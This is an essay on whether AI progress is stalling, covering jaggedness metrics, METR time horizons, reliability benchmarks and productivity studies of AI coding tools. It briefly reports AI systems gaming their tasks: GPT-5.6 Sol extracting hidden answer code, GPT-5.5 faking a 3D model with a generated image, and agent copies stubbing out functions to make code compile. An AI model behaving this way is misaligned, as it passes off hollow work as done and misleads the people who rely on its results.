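Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. That is a good record, but he scored them himself, and several say only that a known problem will "continue". LeCun was wrong about a specific thing he said models could not learn, and Marcus underestimated investors' patience. Predictions that AI would stay unreliable have done better, partly because nobody said how reliable it would have to become to prove them wrong.

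Whether there was a wall is disputed because both sides take credit for the progress that followed. Marcus told an interviewer in November 2026 that companies have surrounded their models with conventional programming since late 2023 and don't like to admit it. Some evidence supports him. In March Anthropic accidentally published the harness of Claude Code, which runs to more than 500,000 lines, and university researchers estimated that 98.4% of it is infrastructure around a simple loop. But lines of code are a poor measure of how much each part contributes to the system's ability. Infobae points out that the harness manages permissions, tools and memory, while the subject expertise comes from the model. Amodei still holds that computing power, data and length of training matter far more than clever methods.

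Marcus's main test is a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Their article, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks, such as following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries with little human help. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. On 3 September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them. Three days later he allowed that OpenAI's Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

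One of the tasks, turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check, now looks achievable. OpenAI says it used Astra to do this for its own proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The bet's terms are stricter, requiring success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The list dates from December 2024, so he did not invent the tasks in response to Astra, but it did set a higher standard than he had used before. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, required AI to complete only three of five tasks by 2029. The later list includes four of those five and adds others that would test the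 most gifted people. The bet itself classifies four of the ten tasks at that level, so a system must complete at least two of them to reach eight. AI could therefore meet Marcus's 2022 standard for AGI and still fail his 2024 one.

By late 2026 Marcus said Astra was impressive and probably a genuine advance, but denied that it was AGI. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models. Mitchell accepts that AI has helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, but still considers the tests inadequate. Bender and Hanna's central claim is about meaning, so better results give them no reason to change it.

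### Useful without being human-level

The claim that these systems will not reach human-level intelligence is different from the claim that they will not change much. Halperin accepts the first, saying that AGI has "absolutely" not arrived even though the models are astounding. Yet he expects the next five years to resemble the dot-com boom, "but twice as fast and twice as hard". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of views in which AI takes over much or nearly all human work without overturning the economic or political order.

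Economic models don't depend on whether a machine understands anything. The growth figures in Anthropic's three scenarios, for example, would be the same if Bender and Hanna were right about meaning. A sceptic who argues that poor reliability will keep AI's effects small has to show that mistakes cancel out the savings.

Checking and correcting AI's work can sometimes take more time than the AI saves. Suppose a report takes an hour to write, and AI drafts it immediately. If checking takes 20 minutes and one draft in ten needs a complete rewrite, the average report takes 20 + 6 = 26 minutes, less than half the original time. But if checking takes 50 minutes and one draft in five needs rewriting, the average is 50 + 12 = 62 minutes, which is slower than writing the report without AI.

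## Whether uneven performance is evening out

Whether AI saves time on that hour-long report depends on how often its drafts fail, and failures are easier to manage if people can predict them. With current AI they often can't. In late 2025 Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several leading chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk, which would have left the car behind. A few months earlier, systems from Google and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The usual name for this pattern is "jagged intelligence", which Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, credits to Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI.

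An AI system's performance is jagged when it does very well on some tasks but fails at others that people find no harder. If this jaggedness lasts, the tasks that AI keeps failing will be the bottlenecks that the bounded-growth view relies on.

The related phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They gave realistic work to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some with the model GPT-4 and some without. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced answers that graders rated about 40% better. On another task, chosen because it lay beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the experiment is better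 evidence of how an unexpected weakness affects people's work than of where the weaknesses are today.

### Measuring a jagged profile

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure jaggedness. They are researchers at Google DeepMind, and they compare a model with people on each task. If the model scores *x* on a task where people average *μ* with a standard deviation of *σ*, its normalised score is

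*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

A *z* of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average, which is better than about 84% of people if their scores follow a bell curve. Morris and colleagues cap *z* at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one superhuman skill does not swamp everything else. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the *z* scores across all *N* tasks:

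*J* = √( Σ(*zᵢ* − *z̄*)² / *N* )

A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has a *J* of zero, so a uniformly bad model counts as perfectly smooth.

In a worked example meant only to illustrate the method, Morris and colleagues give Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a *z* of 1.99 on a mathematics competition and −1.02 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Its average is 0.49 and its *J* is 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, has 2.29 and 0.47, which raises the average to 1.38 and lowers *J* to 0.91. The newer model is better and more even on these tasks, but two tasks are far too few to describe a model.

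An average score can also rise when performance on the weakest task does not improve. The table shows invented *z* scores for one line of models over three years.

| Task | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Summarising | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Scheduling | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Reading floor plans | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| **Average** | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
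| ***J*** | 0.94 | 1.54 | 1.22 |

In year 2 the average rises by a full standard deviation, but the model is as bad at floor plans as before. In year 3 it reads them as well as an average person, yet *J* is higher than in year 1. The index measures unevenness, so it can go up even when the model improves at every task. The cap can also hide unevenness, because a model already at 3 in programming can get much better at it without raising *J*.

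AI's weakest task matters less when a job can be split between AI and people. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, models a job's output as the quality of each task multiplied together. Suppose a job has three tasks, a person does each at a quality of 0.9, and AI manages 0.99, 0.99 and 0.3. The person alone produces 0.73 and the AI alone 0.29, but giving each task to whichever does it better produces 0.88. If these tasks could not be separated, the employer would do better to use the person alone.

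Morris and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, jagged systems will mostly complement workers. They expect smoother systems to have little effect on jobs until they become better value than people, and then to replace them quickly. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, the years before a large change could look uneventful.

### Gaps that have closed

ARC-AGI-1 was the weak spot in the Gemini example, but ARC Prize has since verified a score of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, consists of the puzzle games without instructions that GPT-6 Astra learned to play. People can solve all of these games. According to ARC Prize, the best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September under the standard conditions.

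Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% fourteen months later.

METR's time horizons show the same pattern in software work. In its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR found that the length of tasks models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute later calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. METR's latest findings, from 20 November, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

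Records from real work look less impressive. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam finds that the length of task AI completes with 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Four months is a short period, and OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they gave to AI. But they have early access to the best models and strong reasons to use them, so reluctance is unlikely to explain the slower growth.

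### From half the time to nearly always

A model fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon, and few employers would accept that without checking its work. Its 80% horizon is much shorter. For OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post. The early version of Mythos had horizons of at least 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon was about 5.5 times the 80% horizon for GPT-5 and at least 5.2 times for Mythos, so the two horizons have grown at roughly the same rate.

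METR gets both figures from a curve in which success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*L*/*H*)ᵇ)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *L*, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply *p* falls as *L* grows. The two Mythos figures imply a *b* of about 0.84. With that value, the curve also gives horizons for stricter standards, which METR doesn't publish.

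| Required success rate | Longest task for Mythos | Doublings needed to reach 16 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 16 hours | 0 |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 2.4 |
| 90% | about 70 minutes | 3.8 |
| 99% | about 4 minutes | 7.9 |

The figures in the last two rows are rough, because they come from extending the curve a long way and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. If the trend continued at four months per doubling and the curve kept its shape, Mythos's successors could do 16-hour tasks with 80% success after nine or ten months. Reaching 99% would take more than two and a half years. Supporters of rapid transformation can reply that this is still well within a decade, though sceptics can point out that the trend covers only software tasks that a program can mark.

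### The same task five times

A model's average score also doesn't show whether it would succeed again on the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some software tools fail.

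Accuracy rose quickly over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. There were moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The details are more mixed:

- **Consistency** remained low. Models that could do a task often failed when they tried it again.
- **Handling of faults** was good. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the same request came in different words.
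- **Confidence** became more accurate on average. On GAIA, though, models didn't get better at telling which of their own answers were wrong.
- **Rule-breaking**, such as changing a booking without permission, became less common. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most frequent violation.

The consistency measure can fall when a model improves. For each task it is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A model that fails all five runs gets a perfect 1, because every run has the same result. If it improves to four successes out of five, its consistency falls to 0.36. Models that have recently become able to do many tasks some of the time will therefore look inconsistent, which may explain part of the apparent lack of progress. The newest models, including Astra, came out too late for the study. Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote it, are also the leading advocates of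 the slow-diffusion view.

Another approach is to count only the tasks that a model completes every time. Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, collects several such results. On TaxBench, which uses real tax work, the best model got 78% of tasks right on a single try, but only 29% right on all five tries. A model with a 78% chance of getting each task right on any try would also be expected to score about 29% (0.78⁵). The best model's mistakes are therefore apparently spread over most of the tasks, so an accountant would have to check everything.

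On a banking version of τ-bench, by contrast, the best model succeeded 37% of the time and completed 21% of tasks on all four attempts. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have completed only 2% on all four (0.37⁴). The model must therefore do some tasks dependably and fail others most of the time. This is easier to work with than random failure, because a bank can find out which tasks are safe and hand over only those. The banking result is therefore closer to jaggedness than to randomness, though Arachne treats both it and the earlier result as evidence that AI is unreliable.

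Models also have trouble detecting when a task is missing information. On HiL-Bench, they completed 75 to 89% of programming and database tasks when they had all the information. When testers removed some of it and the models had to request it, success fell to between 4 and 24%. Most benchmarks supply all the necessary information, so they don't reveal this weakness.

### Whole projects and single pieces of work

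Two benchmarks of paid work give very different impressions of what AI can do. GDPval, from OpenAI, tests models on single pieces of work from many occupations and compares the results with a professional's. The Remote Labor Index tests them on whole freelance projects, and in October 2025 the best system completed 2.5% of these to an acceptable standard. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), who introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index*, said that models were already close to human level on the kind of task in GDPval.

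The index contains 240 projects, mostly work that freelancers had already done for clients, such as animated advertisements, architectural drawings and product designs. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. At launch, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI's submissions and missing parts in 36%, including a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. They found corrupted or unusable files in 18%.

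Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, in later tests, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% of projects and its Fable 5 completed 15.8%, about 38 projects and more than six times the original record. Better models are only part of the reason, because the newer systems also had better software and a separate AI "critic" that reviewed the work and sent it back for changes. The spending limit for Fable 5 was $150 per project, compared with $30 in the earlier tests, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The comparison therefore shows how much more customers could get done, but not how much of the gain came from the model itself.

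The most recent GDPval result shows that models are still improving, but it is harder to interpret because it doesn't show how often a client would accept their work. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Opus 5 led a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 1,861 Elo points, over 100 more than Fable 5. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of them.

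Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the gap between the two benchmarks to the content and context of their tasks. The freelance projects include a lot of video, 3D modelling and design, while GDPval has more writing and office work. Task size also matters, because errors compound. A model that gets each part right 80% of the time, independently, would complete only 11% of ten-part projects without a mistake, but would score 80% on a benchmark that gave credit for each part.

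Astra's results also tend to be lower on tests of complete office work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whole workflows. The OSWorld figure covers only the part of the test that needs no internet connection, according to Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). These scores suggest uneven performance but do not measure it, because the tests differ in difficulty and none of the scores comes with a human average.

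A 16-hour time horizon in software doesn't mean that AI can do 16 hours of any office job. On METR's software tasks, models do worse as the work gets longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern across its freelance projects. Current models can finish in minutes some art and coding jobs that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, tasks that a professional does quickly.

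### Why the scores mislead

Faulty questions can make models look worse than they are. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, and companies quoted their models' scores on it for years. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59% of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions, so a perfect programmer could have lost up to 16 percentage points. But OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores, and it concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, so the rise from 5% to 98% spans two versions of the test.

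New benchmarks usually start with low scores because their designers look for tasks that current models can't do. In November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test of advanced work in fields such as chip design, law and finance, on which the best model scores 12%. Difficult work remains, but the low score is weak evidence that progress is slowing, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 also started low, at 0.5%.

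The software around a model can change its score as much as a new model would. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in a setup that deletes its reasoning after every move, and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning. The lower score is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same treatment, but the higher one is probably closer to what a customer would experience, since nobody would choose to delete a product's reasoning after every step.

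Cheating has the opposite effect. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Sol's 50% horizon was anywhere from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating runs. That range covers about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. A cheating run doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly.

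METR also has too few long tasks. It is expensive to write tasks that take an expert several weeks, and to pay experts to do them for comparison. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it used five tasks, one of them a contest to train a small language model quickly. Five hard tasks can reveal a striking ability or failure, but they are too few to estimate a time horizon precisely.

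Using AI to mark the work would be cheaper, but when the Center for AI Safety tried this, its automated judge was too lenient. It estimated that GPT-5.5 had completed 17.9% of the freelance projects, while human evaluators had accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI is still weak at using 3D software. The automated judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it is more useful for tracking progress than for deciding whether AI can do a job.

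### Two explanations

One explanation of the pattern is that weak spots disappear as models improve generally. Imas told Metz that "the valleys in the technology are closing", and many of the weaknesses people pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 have gone. Morris and colleagues take seriously the possibility that jaggedness is temporary, but they expect it to last.

The other is that progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. This works well for mathematics and code, which a computer can check, but less well for a marketing plan. The economist Joshua Gans told Metz that, for this reason, coding is "not representative of everything AI does". Arachne goes further and argues that more computing power will bring few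 large gains outside such fields.

The two explanations predict different things.

| What to look at | If weak spots fill in generally | If progress depends on checkable answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work that no program can mark | Improves along with mathematics and code | Falls further behind |
| Kinds of task that developers have not trained for | Improve with each new model | Improve little until developers train for them |
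| The jaggedness index | Falls over time | Stays high or rises |

The most impressive results don't help much to decide between the two explanations, because both predict fast progress on tasks whose answers a program can check, as in FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and METR's software tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that reliability improved more on τ-bench than on GAIA because τ-bench's tasks are more structured. But GAIA's questions have definite answers too, so ease of checking can't fully explain the difference.

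The Remote Labor Index is the better test, because most of its projects need human judgement and developers can't see 230 of the 240. A sixfold rise in under a year is hard to explain if progress is confined to mathematics and code. However, the software and budgets also changed, which weakens this evidence, and even Fable 5 failed about five projects in six. On present evidence, AI seems to be improving where it was weak, but from a much lower starting point than its mathematics scores would suggest.

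Developers are also trying to make more kinds of work checkable by building practice versions of office software, in which a program checks whether the AI completed a task such as updating a financial model. Arachne doubts this can keep up, since businesses change and people often disagree about what a good result is. If it works, developers will probably fix weaknesses one at a time, starting in the most lucrative fields. Kan and colleagues expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a limited number of valuable fields, and left government, real estate and insurance out of their benchmark.

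## Whether faster work on tasks becomes more finished output

Software is the obvious place to look for gains from AI, because a program can check much of the work and developers took up the tools early. But writing code is only part of making software. People also have to find out what customers need, design the product, review and test the code, and release it.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and 30 of them go on coding. If AI makes the coding five times as fast, those 30 hours shrink to 6 and the project takes 76. A team could then finish 100/76 = 1.32 projects in the time that one used to take. Its output per hour rises by 32%, even though its coding speed rose by 400%. In general, if a share *f* of the time goes on work that becomes *k* times as fast,

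output multiple = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. The table shows the gain in output per hour for a few values.

| Share of time spent coding | Coding twice as fast | Five times as fast | Instant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 18% | 32% | 43% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| 80% | 67% | 178% | 400% |

The last column applies the economy-wide bottleneck formula with an elasticity of substitution of zero, because no amount of extra code can make up for a missing review.

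Faster coding can also add work elsewhere. If AI's code needs 10 extra hours of review, the project in the example takes 86 hours and the gain drops to 16%. With 24 extra hours, the gain disappears. But AI may also speed up testing or design, so the other 70 hours could shrink instead of growing.

### Trials of single tasks

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports that most early studies of AI at work, including trials in writing and customer support, found productivity gains of 15 to 50%. Less experienced workers usually gained the most. One early coding trial found a gain of 56%, but the task was to build a very basic web server, and the model had probably seen many similar programs in training. Most of these studies tested chatbots and autocomplete tools that are now several generations old.

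In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) tested something closer to ordinary work. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed tasks that needed doing, averaging about two hours each, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI.

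The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. Afterwards, the developers still thought AI had cut their time by 20%. If a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI, they believed they had finished it in 80 when it had taken about 119. This is a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

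Becker and colleagues also labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting, and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and AI often lacked the unwritten knowledge that the developers had built up. A newcomer to the same code, or someone starting a small project from scratch, might well have saved time.

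The trial is strong evidence that AI caused the slowdown, because it randomly assigned when developers could use AI. The size of the slowdown is less certain, because the trial had so few developers that the 95% interval runs from 2% to 39%. It also tested only the tools of February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. If METR's time horizon has doubled every four months since then, it has grown at least sixteenfold. The 19% figure, which people still quote, therefore doesn't show whether AI slows developers down in late 2026.

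### Developers who refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the raw results do not establish that AI made either group faster.

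METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time on four of them but makes no difference to the rest, saving her 20% overall. If she submits only the other six tasks, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the gain and that AI was probably speeding these developers up by early 2026, though it can't say by how much. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to put up with working without AI.

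The refusals show that developers value AI, but they do not prove that it saves time. The developers in the first trial also thought they were faster, and some of them said that working with AI took less effort. People may reasonably prefer the easier way of working even if it is no quicker.

Newer tools also make it harder to measure time in this kind of trial. A developer can set an AI agent to work on one task and do another while waiting, so it's unclear how many hours belong to each. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and trials that assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Assigning developers this way would stop them from holding back tasks, but even fewer might agree to take part.

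### A trial at the laboratory bench

Outside software, AI's advice may not help much if the hard part of a task is physical. Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices doing hands-on laboratory work. Leading models had already beaten experts on written tests of laboratory procedures and troubleshooting. But on the trial's main outcome, novices with AI access did not do significantly better than those without.

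Hong and colleagues chose their main outcome and method of analysis in advance, so they could not pick a favourable result afterwards. A trial of this size can miss a modest benefit, so finding no significant difference doesn't mean that AI was useless. The participants were also beginners. A trained biologist might get more from the same advice, because she could carry it out and would notice when it was wrong. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and nobody has published a comparable trial of 2026 models.

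### A company that doubled its pull requests

A company's own records can cover more people for longer than a trial can. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check, and merging adds it to the product.

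He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so they compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same that month. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by roughly 12% when a developer first used AI, and most of the gain came later, as use built up.

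Even the 1.46 estimate is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who had not yet started, give average effects of about 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods attribute too much of the rise in early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI. They may be right, but developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so no method can fully separate its effect from the enthusiasm of the people who use it most.

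Engineers don't seem to have split the same work into smaller pull requests to reach a target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. New features per developer about doubled, but bug fixes rose to 2.6 times their earlier number. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or for new ones that AI had introduced.

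The gain depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but the estimate for older projects was 12%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This is consistent with METR's first trial, in which developers worked on large, mature projects. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and set no limit on spending on it, which reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. He and colleagues therefore treat their result as an upper bound for the industry.

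### The queue for review

While the company's number of pull requests roughly tripled, the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each person had about twice as many to check. The company responded mainly by handing reviews to AI, which reviewed 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

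The bottleneck did not limit measured output because the company let work bypass it. Whether that was wise depends on how many defects got through. Developers did not undo a larger share of their changes than before, which is reassuring, but a change can cause problems months later without anyone undoing it.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. These before-and-after figures don't prove that AI caused the incidents. Volunteers on open-source projects may check code even less. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that people closed most AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review, and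 approved those from less established contributors fastest.

If nobody reads the code, a company can appear to have removed the review bottleneck when it has only postponed the work of finding and fixing mistakes. The number of merged pull requests would be the same in both cases.

### From lines of code to releases

A merged pull request is not yet a finished product. Demirer and colleagues measured output at successive stages of software development, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. Lines of code go into commits, which are saved sets of changes, then into pull requests, projects, and finally releases, the packaged versions that people can install.

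They also compared three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, an interactive agent writes and edits files under supervision, and an autonomous agent works on a task alone and returns the result. The table shows how much each measure rose about five to seven months after developers adopted a tool.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three kinds together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
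| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | about 1,600% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The last column adds up estimates from different groups of developers, so the often-quoted fall from 180% to 30% doesn't describe any one group. But the gain also shrinks within the column for interactive agents, from 109% for commits to 20% for releases.

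Demirer and colleagues matched each developer with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately. But developers might adopt a new tool just as they begin a busy spell, so the researchers ran the same analysis on two tools that did not involve AI. It showed no lasting effect on commits for one tool and a 23% increase for the other. The timing of adoption might therefore explain some of AI's apparent effect on commits, but not most of it. It would matter more for releases, where the whole estimated effect is only 20 to 30%.

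They explain the shrinkage by how poorly AI's output substitutes for human effort at the next stage. Their estimate of this elasticity of substitution is 0.25, lower than the 0.5 in Anthropic's economic model or the 0.6 in GATE. Let *θ* be the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1% more input from the stage before, with human effort unchanged. Unlimited input would then multiply the stage's output by

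(1 − *θ*)^(−*σ*/(1−*σ*))

With *θ* at 0.5 and *σ* at 0.25, the result is 1.26, so an infinite supply of free code would raise output at the next stage by only 26%.

That is a short-run result, because companies can move people from writing code to reviewing it, or have AI review it, as the company in He and colleagues' study did. The gain also shrinks for reasons other than bottlenecks. AI tends to write longer code for the same job, so some of the extra lines don't represent extra work. And 30% more releases could mean more than 30% more software if each release contains more. The release figures also exclude everyone who had not made a release in the weeks before adopting the tool, so they miss people whom AI helped to finish something for the first time.

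Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app stores, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release has not risen in any. More of the new apps have almost no users, perhaps because they are poor or because people need time to find them. Either way, faster programming doesn't give people more time to use apps. This evidence leaves out software that companies write for themselves and improvements to existing apps, where much of the value may lie.

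These results are already ageing too. The study covered agents that developers adopted in 2025, and the effect of Claude Code on its earliest users rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, that November. Demirer and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to better models. A second study, by He and colleagues, found a similar rise, but they link it to developers' growing use of the tools and say they can't separate that from the new models. The cause matters because better models reach everyone at once, while each company has to build up its own experience.

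### Half a million lines in eleven days

One project in May 2026 went much faster than these averages would suggest. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and Claude Code is built on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that a small team would have needed a year. He did it in 11 days with an early version of Anthropic's Fable 5.

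He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate typical pieces of Zig, and tried the method on three files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked through all 1,448 files. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

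The copies needed supervision. Early on they disrupted one another's work, and when Sumner asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the difficult functions with empty ones. He spent most of the 11 days reading what they produced and changing their instructions. Programmers had long considered rewrites of this kind a terrible idea, and Sumner says he would not have stopped other work on Bun for a year to do one. The gain was therefore more than time saved on a planned job, and a trial that times people on tasks they already intend to do would miss it.

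Several things made the port possible:

- **The old program defined the task.** Sumner asked for a close translation with as few changes in behaviour as possible, so nobody had to decide what the new version should do.
- **The tests already existed.** Bun's test suite makes about a million checks. It is written in a third language, TypeScript, so it worked on the Rust version too.
- **The compiler produced a list of errors.** It found about 16,000, which Sumner could divide among the copies.
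- **An expert was in charge.** Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself and could tell when a plausible fix was wrong.

Even here, writing the code took only about two of the 11 days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and most of the rest went on making the code compile and pass its tests. Claude Code switched to the new version on 17 June, about six weeks after the work began. In mid-July the latest stable public release of Bun was still the old version.

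Sumner works at Anthropic, which has owned Bun since December 2025, so he has a reason to present the port favourably. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, confirmed one part of Sumner's account when he found an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code. This shows that the new version is in daily use, but not how many new bugs it contains or how easy it will be to maintain.

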